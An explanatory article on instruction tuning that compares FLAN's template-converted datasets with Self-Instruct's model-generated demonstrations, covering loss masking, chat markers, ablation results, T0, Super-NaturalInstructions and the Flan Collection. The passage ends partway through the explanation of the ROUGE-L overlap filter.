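# Instruction tuning on converted datasets and on self-generated demonstrations: FLAN and Self-Instruct compared

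## From predicting text to following instructions

Instruction tuning is a stage of training that teaches a language model to carry out requests instead of only continuing text. Developers show the model many requests, each with a suitable answer, and adjust the model until it tends to produce answers of that kind. FLAN and Self-Instruct are two early methods of getting these requests and answers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) introduced FLAN, which rewords existing research datasets as instructions. A year later, in *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues at the University of Washington and other institutions (2022) had a model write both the requests and the answers, starting from 175 tasks written by people.

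### What a base model does with a request

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust it step by step to put more probability on the token that actually follows. FLAN's underlying model, LaMDA-PT, has 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Google pretrained it on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

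To get text out of it, a program picks a next token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Everything a base model produces is therefore a guess at how a document would go on, and in a document the line after a question may well be another question. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives this example:

| Request | Base model's likely continuation | Instruction-tuned model's answer |
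|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy? | The capital of France is Paris. |

Real outputs look much the same. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3, the company's 175-billion-parameter base model of 2020, learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants. In one sample OpenAI published, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced more requests in the same style, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. When Wei and colleagues asked LaMDA-PT to translate "The dog runs" into French, the model continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

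Newer base models still sometimes continue a prompt instead of answering it. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) asked three such models for an original solution to the troubles of Clara, an overworked student. The base version of Gemma-3-12B continued with marking rules that gave partial credit for good ideas and noted that creativity would count. The request reads like a classroom exercise, so this is a rather good guess at how the document continues, but it is useless as an answer.

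Repetition is another common failure. Efrat and Levy (2020), in *The Turking Test*, asked GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to write out a given word or character of a sentence. It got at most 2% right, fewer than it would have got by giving the most common word or character every time, and a large share of its outputs were senseless repeats. (The task is an awkward one for language models in general. FLAN failed at it too, in an example that Wei and colleagues show.)

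Wang, Kordi and colleagues found that GPT-3, given plain instructions, usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and continued past any sensible stopping point. On 119 test tasks it scored 0.068 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1 using their longest common subsequence of words. Papers usually multiply this score by 100, giving 6.8 here. The extra text probably lowered the score further, because ROUGE-L penalizes extra words even when a response contains the right ones.

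A pretrained model can fail to follow an instruction for a task it is able to do. Zero-shot prompting asks a model to do a task with no worked examples in the prompt, while few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the request. Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT both ways on French-to-English translation using BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. It scored 7.2 zero-shot and 34.7 with five examples. The model was the same in both runs, but after five solved translations and a sixth French sentence, the most likely next line is a translation.

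Much early work with GPT-3 consisted of rewriting tasks as text for the model to continue. To ask whether one statement followed from another, a user would write the first statement, then "question:" and the second, then "true, false, or neither? answer:". A base model needs little help with tasks that already involve continuing text. On COPA, a test that asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third, LaMDA-PT scored 90% zero-shot, against 50% for guessing. Base models fail at requests largely because of the form requests take, which instruction tuning makes familiar. How far it also adds new abilities is disputed.

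### What the model trains on

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that text is a set of demonstrations, and the model learns to reproduce the responses in them. Instruction tuning is SFT on demonstrations of many different tasks, each stated as an instruction. The hope is that the model will also follow instructions for tasks it never trained on.

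A demonstration has an instruction, an optional input and a response. For example, the instruction might be "Translate this sentence to French", the input "The dog runs." and the response "Le chien court." The same task can sometimes be divided in more than one way. Wang, Kordi and colleagues point out that "write an essay about school safety" can be an instruction with no input, or a general instruction to write an essay can take "school safety" as its input. They allow both forms for variety. In training, the software joins the instruction and input into a single prompt and places the response after it, so the distinction disappears.

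The training objective is nearly the one from pretraining. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of a dozen instruction datasets, write it in a form equivalent to this:

$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. The logarithm is natural. The mask $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to the response and 0 if it belongs to the prompt. $L$ is the loss, which training minimizes.

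Suppose the prompt is the question about France and the response has two tokens, "Paris" and a token that marks the end of the text. Say the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and the end token a probability of 0.25.

| Token | Probability | Mask | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token of the question | any | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 |
| End of text | 0.25 | 1 | 1.386 |
| Total | | | 2.079 |

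A token's loss is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For a two-token response with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the losses add up to the negative logarithm of 0.125, the probability of the whole response (0.5 × 0.25). Training adjusts the parameters slightly to lower this total. If both probabilities rose to 0.9, the total would fall to 0.211. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else.

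Masking removes the prompt from the loss, so the model is not trained to predict text that the user will supply. The model still conditions every response token on the prompt. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, they masked the prompt by setting its weight in the loss to zero.

In practice, many trainers divide the sum by the number of response tokens in the data, which in the example gives 2.079 / 2, or about 1.04. A response of 300 tokens then has a hundred times the weight of one with three. The mask can also exclude most of the text from the loss. Wang, Ivison and colleagues report average lengths of 355.7 for prompts and 31.2 for responses in Flan V2, a later and larger collection built on FLAN, so only about 8% of its text counts toward the loss. For the Self-Instruct data, the averages are 41.5 and 29.3, so about 41% counts.

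Whether to exclude the prompt tokens from the loss is an open question. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, include the instruction tokens and leave out only the fixed formatting tokens. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, fine-tuned five base models on three datasets with 35 combinations of prompt weight and response weight, 525 models in all. The standard setting, with no weight on the prompt and full weight on the response, never had the best average score for any pairing of model and dataset. The best setting for each pairing beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the best of the 35 settings was picked using the same benchmark scores that measure the gain, and in nine of the fifteen pairings the gain was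 under 5%. A small weight on the prompt may well help, but masking the prompt completely remains the convention.

### Chat markers and the end of a response

Developers mark where the user's words end and a chat model's should begin with special tokens that ordinary text does not contain. In the format of Wang, Ivison and colleagues, one marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and an end-of-text token closes each response. When someone uses the finished model, the software wraps their message in these markers and adds the one that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the text, as it always did, but training on many thousands of examples in this layout has made an answer the most likely continuation. Another marker often introduces a system message, which contains standing information and directions, such as the date or the tone to adopt.

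The end-of-text token is part of the response, so the mask leaves it in the loss. The loss penalizes the model for giving this token a low probability at the end of an answer, just as it would for a wrong word, and this teaches the model to stop. At run time, the software ends generation when the token appears. In conversations of several turns, trainers include either every assistant turn or only the last one in the loss, and mask everything the user wrote.

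Cheng and colleagues measured how often base and tuned models fail to stop. They drew 10,000 outputs from each model on each of four kinds of task, with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and counted the outputs that reached the limit without an end token. The share was as high as 4.3% for the base models, but for the tuned versions it was zero in ten of twelve cases and never above 0.12%. Base models can also stop too early. When a coding prompt ended with the mark that closes a block of code, they often returned nothing, presumably because that mark often ends the document in their pretraining text.

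Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior quickly. RLHF Book includes an exercise that fine-tunes a base model of about a billion parameters on demonstrations written by people. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers, but after a few hundred training steps it gives short answers and stops. A small drawback is that the tuned models Cheng and colleagues tested, when given an unfinished sentence to complete, sometimes commented on it or asked what the user wanted instead of finishing it as a base model would.

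Reinforcement learning often follows instruction tuning. For InstructGPT, the tuned successor to GPT-3, OpenAI first fine-tuned the language model on demonstrations written by people. It then trained a second model to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, and used that model's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Unlike supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to copy responses from a file, reinforcement learning scores responses that the model produces itself, so the model must already be able to make a fair attempt at a request.

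### Who writes the demonstrations

The loss is indifferent to where a response came from. Developers have three sources, and the choice among them separates FLAN from Self-Instruct.

One source of demonstrations is people, who either write them for the purpose or have already made datasets for other research. FLAN uses 62 such public datasets, converted with templates, which are fixed wordings with slots for the fields of each example. Human work is expensive, and Wang, Kordi and colleagues complain that people writing for these collections tend to choose tasks already popular in language research.

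A model can also generate its own training data. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 generated new tasks from a few existing ones, wrote their inputs and responses, and was then trained on the examples that passed a filter. People contributed little beyond the 175 seed tasks.

The last is a different and usually stronger model, the teacher, whose outputs are used to train a student model. This is called distillation, and the data are called teacher-generated data or imitation data. A well-known example is Alpaca, a set of 52,002 demonstrations written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

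Requests and responses can come from different sources, as in the last row of this table. All the counts except FLAN's are from Wang, Ivison and colleagues.

| Dataset | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the responses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Researchers' templates, filled from existing datasets | Existing datasets | 62 datasets, at most 30,000 examples from each |
| Dolly | People | People | 15,011 |
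| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 82,439 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 |
| ShareGPT | Users of chatbots | Various models | 168,864 |

Whether demonstrations count as self-generated depends on which model trains on them. GPT-3 wrote the Self-Instruct demonstrations, so they are self-generated when GPT-3 trains on them. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA on the same demonstrations, LLaMA was learning from another model's output. Any test that trains a base model other than GPT-3 on the FLAN data and on the Self-Instruct data therefore compares the two datasets, but does not show how well a model learns from its own output.

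## How FLAN turns existing datasets into instructions

By 2021, researchers had published many datasets that pair each text with the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a film review is favorable. Such a record needs only a request in ordinary words to become a demonstration. Bosma and Wei (2021) explain in *Introducing FLAN* that creating instructions from scratch would have taken considerable resources, so the team wrote templates and used software to convert the datasets.

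### Sixty-two datasets in twelve clusters

Wei and colleagues took their 62 datasets from TensorFlow Datasets, a public library, and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task.

| Cluster | What the model has to do | Example dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Decide whether one statement follows from another | RTE |
| Reading comprehension | Answer a question about a passage | BoolQ |
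| Closed-book question answering | Answer a question without a passage to consult | Natural Questions |
| Commonsense reasoning | Pick the likely cause, effect or continuation | COPA |
| Coreference resolution | Work out whom or what a pronoun refers to | Winogrande |
| Reading comprehension with commonsense | Answer questions that need both a passage and everyday knowledge | CosmosQA |
| Sentiment analysis | Say whether a text is positive or negative | IMDB |
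| Paraphrase detection | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | MRPC |
| Struct-to-text | Put structured data into sentences | WebNLG |
| Translation | Translate a sentence | WMT'14 English–French |
| Summarization | Shorten a text | XSum |
| Miscellaneous | Classify questions, judge grammar, do mathematics and so on | CoLA |

In most of these clusters, the response is a label, a choice or a short phrase. Sorting datasets into clusters takes some judgment, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. For example, paraphrase detection overlaps with natural language inference, because two sentences with the same meaning imply each other.

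### One record, two templates

The team wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Datasets in the same cluster needed separate templates because, for example, a question written for movie reviews does not suit restaurant reviews. For each training example, the software picks one of the dataset's ten templates at random and fills in its slots.

Take an invented record of the kind that inference datasets contain. Its premise is "The museum closes at five on Sundays", its hypothesis is "Visitors can enter the museum at six on Sunday", and its label is "contradiction". Two of FLAN's wordings turn it into these demonstrations:

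| Template | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| {premise} Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "{hypothesis}"? | The museum closes at five on Sundays. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Visitors can enter the museum at six on Sunday"? OPTIONS: Yes / It's impossible to say / No | No |
| Premise: {premise} Hypothesis: {hypothesis} Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | Premise: The museum closes at five on Sundays. Hypothesis: Visitors can enter the museum at six on Sunday. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? OPTIONS: Yes / It's impossible to say / No | No |

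Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task. For a sentiment dataset, a reversed template uses the label to request, for example, a positive movie review, and the original review becomes the response. The same records can therefore also train the model to write.

FLAN lists the accepted answers after the word OPTIONS in the prompt to address a problem with scoring classification. The usual method compares the probabilities that the model gives to a few fixed answers and takes the highest. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.30 and "yes" 0.25, and spreads another 0.35 over "yeah", "correct" and "it does". Comparing only "yes" with "no" selects "no", although the model puts twice as much probability on an affirmative answer. With the answers listed, the model can learn to put its probability on those exact words. FLAN's evaluation still ranks the listed answers. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*,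 a later and much larger collection, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) instead let the model write its answer freely, which they consider a more realistic test.

### How often each dataset appears

The datasets differ greatly in size. CB, an inference dataset, has 250 training examples, while the third round of ANLI, a harder inference dataset, has 100,459. FLAN uses at most 30,000 training examples from any dataset.

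A second limit controls how often training draws on each dataset. It comes from Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, which introduced Google's T5 models. Their rule is:

$$r_m = \frac{\min(e_m, K)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min(e_n, K)}$$

Here $r_m$ is the probability that the next training example comes from dataset $m$, $e_m$ is the number of examples in that dataset, $N$ is the number of datasets, and $K$ is the limit. FLAN sets $K$ to 3,000. With only three datasets, the shares would be:

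| Examples in the dataset | Counted as | Share with the limit | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 46.2% | 9.0% |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 46.2% | 89.6% |

Examples beyond a dataset's first 3,000 add variety but don't increase how often the dataset is sampled. The largest dataset supplies as many training examples as the middle one, so each of its records appears a tenth as often as a record from the middle one. If most datasets are above the limit, the mixture is nearly equal, with smaller shares for the few below it.

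The reduction for small datasets matters, because a model that sees the same few hundred records over and over starts to memorize them. When Raffel and colleagues gave every task an equal share in training T5, the average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was 76.1. The best limit they tried brought it to 81.7. For most tasks there was a middle value of $K$ that worked best, with worse results on either side. (Their limits were far higher than FLAN's, from about 65,000 to 2.1 million, and they tested on the tasks they had trained on.)

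Wei and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA-PT for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens in total, which is one ten-thousandth of the amount used in pretraining. Inputs could have up to 1,024 tokens and responses up to 256, and they packed several short examples into one sequence to save computation. A run took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips.

### Why whole clusters are held out

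FLAN is meant to follow instructions for tasks it has not trained on, so testing it requires deciding what counts as a new task. Holding out a single dataset is a weak test because, as Bosma and Wei point out, training on one question-answering dataset may help with another. Wei and colleagues therefore hold out the whole cluster of related datasets. To test natural language inference, they train a model on no inference datasets, and they also exclude paraphrase detection because it is so similar. Each tested cluster needs its own model, so the published FLAN results come from several models trained on different mixtures of datasets.

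Test questions could still have appeared in the pretraining text. Wei and colleagues looked for test examples that shared a run of roughly 13 words with that text, then scored the model again without them. They found no sign that overlap had inflated the results overall, although for some datasets few examples remained to check. In DROP, a reading test, only 61 of 9,536 examples had no match.

### Results on held-out tasks

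Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets, and few-shot GPT-3 on ten. Some of the zero-shot scores are below, as percentages of correct answers or, for translation, BLEU scores. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates.

| Task | LaMDA-PT | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-to-English translation | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| OpenbookQA, science questions | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
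| StoryCloze, choosing the end of a story | 79.5 | 83.2 | 92.2 |
| RTE, inference | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
| ANLI round 2, harder inference | 39.9 | 35.4 | 43.9 |
| Winogrande, pronouns | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

The count of 20 uses the best template for each dataset, which the team chose on a small development set. Scores can vary widely between templates, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points on RTE and 14.7 on CB, which has only 56 test examples. A user who tries only one wording should expect performance closer to the average across templates.

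Comparing FLAN with its base model, LaMDA-PT, is the better way to measure what instruction tuning did, but some of the largest gains are less dramatic than they look. On French-to-English translation, LaMDA-PT did almost as well with five solved examples in the prompt as FLAN did without any, so tuning mostly replaced the examples. Solved examples still helped FLAN, however. Adding them to its prompts raised its average in every cluster the team tested, most of all in tasks with long or complicated outputs, and made its performance vary less between templates.

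FLAN's instruction tuning helped least on tasks that resemble pretraining. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets phrased as text to complete. The losses were small. The score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a paragraph, fell from 57.0 to 56.4, and the score on WSC273, a pronoun test, fell from 81.0 to 80.8. Wei and colleagues conclude that an instruction is largely redundant when the task is to finish a sentence.

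Results from T0 give some support for this. Sanh, Webson and colleagues trained T0 in much the same way as FLAN and released it a month later, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). T0's median score on HellaSwag was 33.65% with instructions in the prompt and 57.93% without them. On Winogrande, though, removing the instructions made little difference, so redundancy cannot be the whole explanation.

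### Clusters, instructions and model size

To find out where the gains came from, Wei and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that retrain a model with one part of the setup changed. In the first, they held out inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, and trained on one to seven of the other clusters. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. They added the clusters in a fixed order, largest first, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of task helps most.

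Increasing the number of datasets per cluster from one to four also improved the held-out average by almost 10%. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one had almost no effect. This surprised the team, who had written ten to stop the model from overfitting to a single wording.

Sanh and colleagues got a different result with T0. Raising the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 improved the median score on eight of 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread in scores between wordings on seven. They suspect that this is because their prompts varied more. Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions wrote the prompts and were encouraged to be creative. In one prompt for paraphrase detection, the user is a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. A model probably learns less from ten close rewordings of "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?"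 than from a few requests that differ in situation and length.

In a further ablation, Wei and colleagues removed the instructions to test whether training on many tasks is enough, regardless of how the tasks are worded. They trained one model on only inputs and outputs, and another on inputs preceded only by the name of the task and dataset.

| Training prompt | Test prompt | Inference | Reading | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
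|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Input only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

The comparison with the model that scored 37.3 is somewhat unfair, because that model was given no instructions until the test. The model in the last row is a fairer comparison, since its training and test prompts have the same form, and it still scores 8.2 points below FLAN. Its high inference score comes largely from CB, which has 56 test examples. The wording of the instructions appears to help, at least for a model of this size.

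Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest models on held-out tasks but made the three smallest worse. They suggest that learning about 40 training tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. If that were right, instruction tuning would be useful only to those who could run very large models.

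### T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

Within weeks, results from T0 contradicted FLAN's finding on model size. Sanh and colleagues also used 62 datasets in 12 tasks, but they started from T5. Their main version, with 11 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of 11 held-out datasets, and even their version with 3 billion gained from the tuning. They too held out entire types of task, including inference and coreference, so their results do conflict with FLAN's.

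Besides size, T5 differs from LaMDA-PT in architecture and pretraining. Its encoder processes the prompt, and a separate decoder generates the response. It was pretrained mostly to fill in missing pieces of text, then more briefly to predict the next token. Sanh and colleagues give T5's design and pretraining, along with their own more varied prompts, as the likely reasons that small models gained, but they did not run an experiment to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts.

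Super-NaturalInstructions went much further in the number of tasks. Its 88 contributors, who were researchers and students, supplied 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Their instructions read more like directions for a human annotator, with a definition averaging 56.6 words against 8.2 for FLAN, plus examples of right and usually also wrong answers. Wang, Mishra and colleagues held out 12 types and trained T5 on the rest. They called the resulting model Tk-Instruct. On 119 English test tasks, they got these scores on ROUGE-L, here multiplied by 100:

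| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| T5, before instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |

All the models got a definition and two solved examples in the prompt. Tk-Instruct had trained on this format, which gave it an advantage over the others. This advantage can be large. T0 had trained on short requests without examples, and in the unfamiliar format it barely improved on the T5 model it started from. A model trained on one style of instruction can therefore lose most of the benefit when the instructions are written in another style.

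The collection was also large enough to test the effect of the number of tasks separately from the effect of the amount of data. Using T5 with 3 billion parameters, Wang, Mishra and colleagues found that performance on new tasks rose by about the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, up to all 757 English tasks. Adding examples of the same task stopped helping at about 64. A T5 model with roughly 770 million parameters trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, nearly matching the 48.4 of the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks. This suggests that most of the 30,000 examples FLAN allowed per dataset were unnecessary, although the two projects used different models and tests.

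### Flan-T5 and the Flan Collection

In 2022, Google merged FLAN, the T0 data and Super-NaturalInstructions with new dialogue, programming and reasoning tasks (Longpre and Roberts, 2023, in a blog post titled *The Flan Collection*). It used the result to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, the latter with up to 540 billion parameters. The research paper behind the post, also titled *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), reports 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples.

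The Flan Collection made three changes besides adding tasks. First, it mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts, along with some chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Second, it extended FLAN's reversed templates with input inversion, in which the model gets the answer and has to produce the question. Third, it balanced the sources by leaving each one out of an equal mixture in turn to see what was lost, then setting the weights partly by intuition. The original FLAN data and the T0 data were the most valuable for held-out questions.

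The table gives the scores of T5 with 3 billion parameters when Longpre and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time or used an older collection instead. Each cell lists the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score. Held-in tasks appear in the training data but are tested on new examples. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks on which untuned PaLM had done worse than people.

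| Training data | Held-in tasks | Chain-of-thought tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| Without chain of thought | 73.3 / 73.2 | 28.8 / 24.6 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| Without input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| Without balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 32.3 / 30.5 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
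| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 / 62.2 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |
| FLAN 2021 only | 68.4 / 56.3 | 24.6 / 22.7 | 41.4 / 34.8 | 28.1 / 28.3 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions only | 50.3 / 42.2 | 13.8 / 14.3 | 35.6 / 31.1 | 10.4 / 15.6 |

Input inversion, which trains the model to write a question that fits a given answer, hardly affects the held-in tasks, but removing it lowers MMLU scores by 8.6 points zero-shot and 11.2 few-shot. This training apparently helps the model with other kinds of tasks. Balancing only requires choosing mixture weights, and removing it lowers every score in the table.

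Adding few-shot prompts to the training mixture raised the zero-shot MMLU score by three points, although Longpre and colleagues had expected it to make a small model worse at zero-shot prompts. In a separate experiment, making only 5% of the training prompts few-shot clearly improved zero-shot performance. Longpre and Roberts write that mixing improves results in all settings, but in the table, zero-shot scores on chain-of-thought tasks and on BIG-Bench Hard were slightly higher without the few-shot prompts. On zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard, even the 2021 data did better than the full collection.

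Results from Longpre and colleagues weigh against the claim that small models cannot benefit. They trained five sizes of T5, up to 11 billion parameters, on sets ranging from eight tasks to the whole collection. On MMLU, every size except the smallest kept improving until it had all the tasks. Held-in performance peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined slightly, though larger models peaked later and declined less. Capacity does impose a limit, as Wei and colleagues suspected, but the limit appears far beyond 40 tasks and reduces performance much less.

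FLAN's original ablation was a stricter test than the Flan Collection's. It removed every dataset of the tested type, while the Flan Collection held out MMLU itself but trained on many other question-answering datasets. T0 and Tk-Instruct met the stricter standard with models of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, so they are better evidence against a general size threshold. The harm at 8 billion parameters was probably specific to LaMDA-PT and the FLAN recipe. Sanh and colleagues proposed two explanations, the base model and the prompts. The base model looks more likely, because a 3-billion-parameter T5 tuned only on FLAN's 2021 data reached 41.4% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Nobody appears to have settled the question with a direct test.

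Collecting more tasks is also not enough by itself. The 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML was tuned on 2,207 tasks, about 94% of which are also in the Flan Collection. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 still scored higher on few-shot MMLU, with 52.4% against 47.1%. Longpre and colleagues suspect that Flan's more varied templates and mixed prompts explain the difference, though the models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

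### What converted datasets leave out

Researchers build datasets around tasks they can score automatically, but people who use chatbots have other priorities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) classified the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. The paper gives this mismatch as one reason people preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data.

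Long answers are scarce as well. FLAN cut responses off at 256 tokens, perhaps 200 words, and responses in its successor, Flan V2, average about 31 tokens. Wang, Mishra and colleagues report the same skew toward short outputs in Super-NaturalInstructions, which they think may reflect the tasks available in the field. If so, converting more datasets will not correct it. Reversed templates help a little because they turn whole reviews and passages into responses, but those responses are limited to the kinds of text the datasets contain.

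FLAN's instructions are also short and simple, typically a single sentence. When asked to answer a question in Danish, the model translated the question into Danish instead, plausibly because it had trained on so many translation tasks.

The most basic limit of templates is that they can reword or reverse the records in a dataset but cannot supply a task for which no dataset exists, such as planning a week of meals for someone who hates cooking. Contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions got around this in a few cases by inventing tasks whose answers are easy to compute, like finding the longest palindrome in a string. That does not work for a meal plan, which has no single correct answer. Longpre and colleagues expected synthetic data to supplement converted datasets by extending the range of tasks, especially in creative writing and open-ended dialogue.

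## How Self-Instruct makes a model write its own training tasks

A base model tends to continue a request with more requests, which makes it a poor assistant but useful for inventing tasks. Given a numbered list of tasks, it will most likely add another task, and given several solved tasks followed by an unsolved one, it will most likely write an answer. Wang, Kordi and colleagues used both kinds of prompt to generate 52,445 instructions with examples from GPT-3, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

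### The pipeline step by step

Self-Instruct starts from 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. The researchers and their labmates wrote these without consulting existing datasets. Twenty-five of the seeds are classification tasks, in which the answer has to come from a small set of labels. All 175 go into a task pool, and the process then repeats four steps:

1. The software picks eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by GPT-3. It numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list as far as Task 15, so one prompt can yield up to seven new instructions.
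2. GPT-3 sorts each new instruction into classification or not. The prompt for this step shows 31 seed instructions with the right verdict, 12 of them classification tasks and 19 not.
3. GPT-3 writes examples for the instruction. For most tasks it writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the response. For classification tasks it writes a label and then an input to match.
4. The software removes instructions that are too similar to existing ones, along with malformed examples. The remaining tasks join the pool, and later prompts can draw on them.

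At the end, the team fine-tunes the same GPT-3 on the whole collection, seeds included. Here is how an invented task would pass through each stage:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| New instruction | After "Task 9:", GPT-3 writes "Say whether the sentence contains a spelling mistake". |
| Sorting | The next prompt ends with this instruction and asks whether it is classification. GPT-3 continues with "Yes". |
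| Examples | GPT-3 writes the label "Mistake" and then "She recieved the parcel on Monday." It writes the label "No mistake" and then "The train leaves at nine." |
| Filtering | The most similar instruction in the pool is "Find out whether the email contains a phone number". The overlap score is 0.47, below the limit of 0.7, so the new task passes. |
| Return to the pool | The instruction may now appear among the eight in a later prompt. |
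| Fine-tuning | The prompt contains the instruction and "She recieved the parcel on Monday." GPT-3 learns to respond "Mistake". |

For classification tasks, GPT-3 writes the labels before the inputs to avoid a bias toward one label. When it wrote the inputs first for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, presumably because most sentences in its pretraining text are grammatical. Nearly all the examples would then have the same label, and a model could do well in training by always giving that label. Starting from the labels makes GPT-3 write an input for each one, but the input may not match its label. For example, GPT-3 may write a grammatical sentence for the label "Mistake".

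Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next token. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.7 for writing new instructions, where they wanted variety, and to zero for sorting instructions and writing examples, so that the most probable token was always chosen. The solved tasks in the prompts for writing examples always came from the seeds, so a wrong answer from the model was never used as an example for later answers. A bad instruction, however, could reappear in a later prompt and influence the instructions that followed.

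The paper presents the process as a single loop, but Wang and colleagues' released code has a separate script for each stage. The stages can run separately because the prompt for new tasks contains only instructions, so the software can generate many instructions before GPT-3 answers any.

For fine-tuning, Self-Instruct varied the prompt layout, for example by sometimes leaving out "Task:" or "Input:", so that GPT-3 would not depend on one format. It made two passes over the data in training. Generating the dataset cost about $600 at OpenAI's prices in December 2022, and fine-tuning cost another $338.

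### What the overlap filter measures

The filter in step 4 uses ROUGE-L, the same score that the team used to grade responses. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed it to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. It relies on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If one text has $m$ words, the other has $n$, and the longest common subsequence has $\text{LCS}$ words, then:

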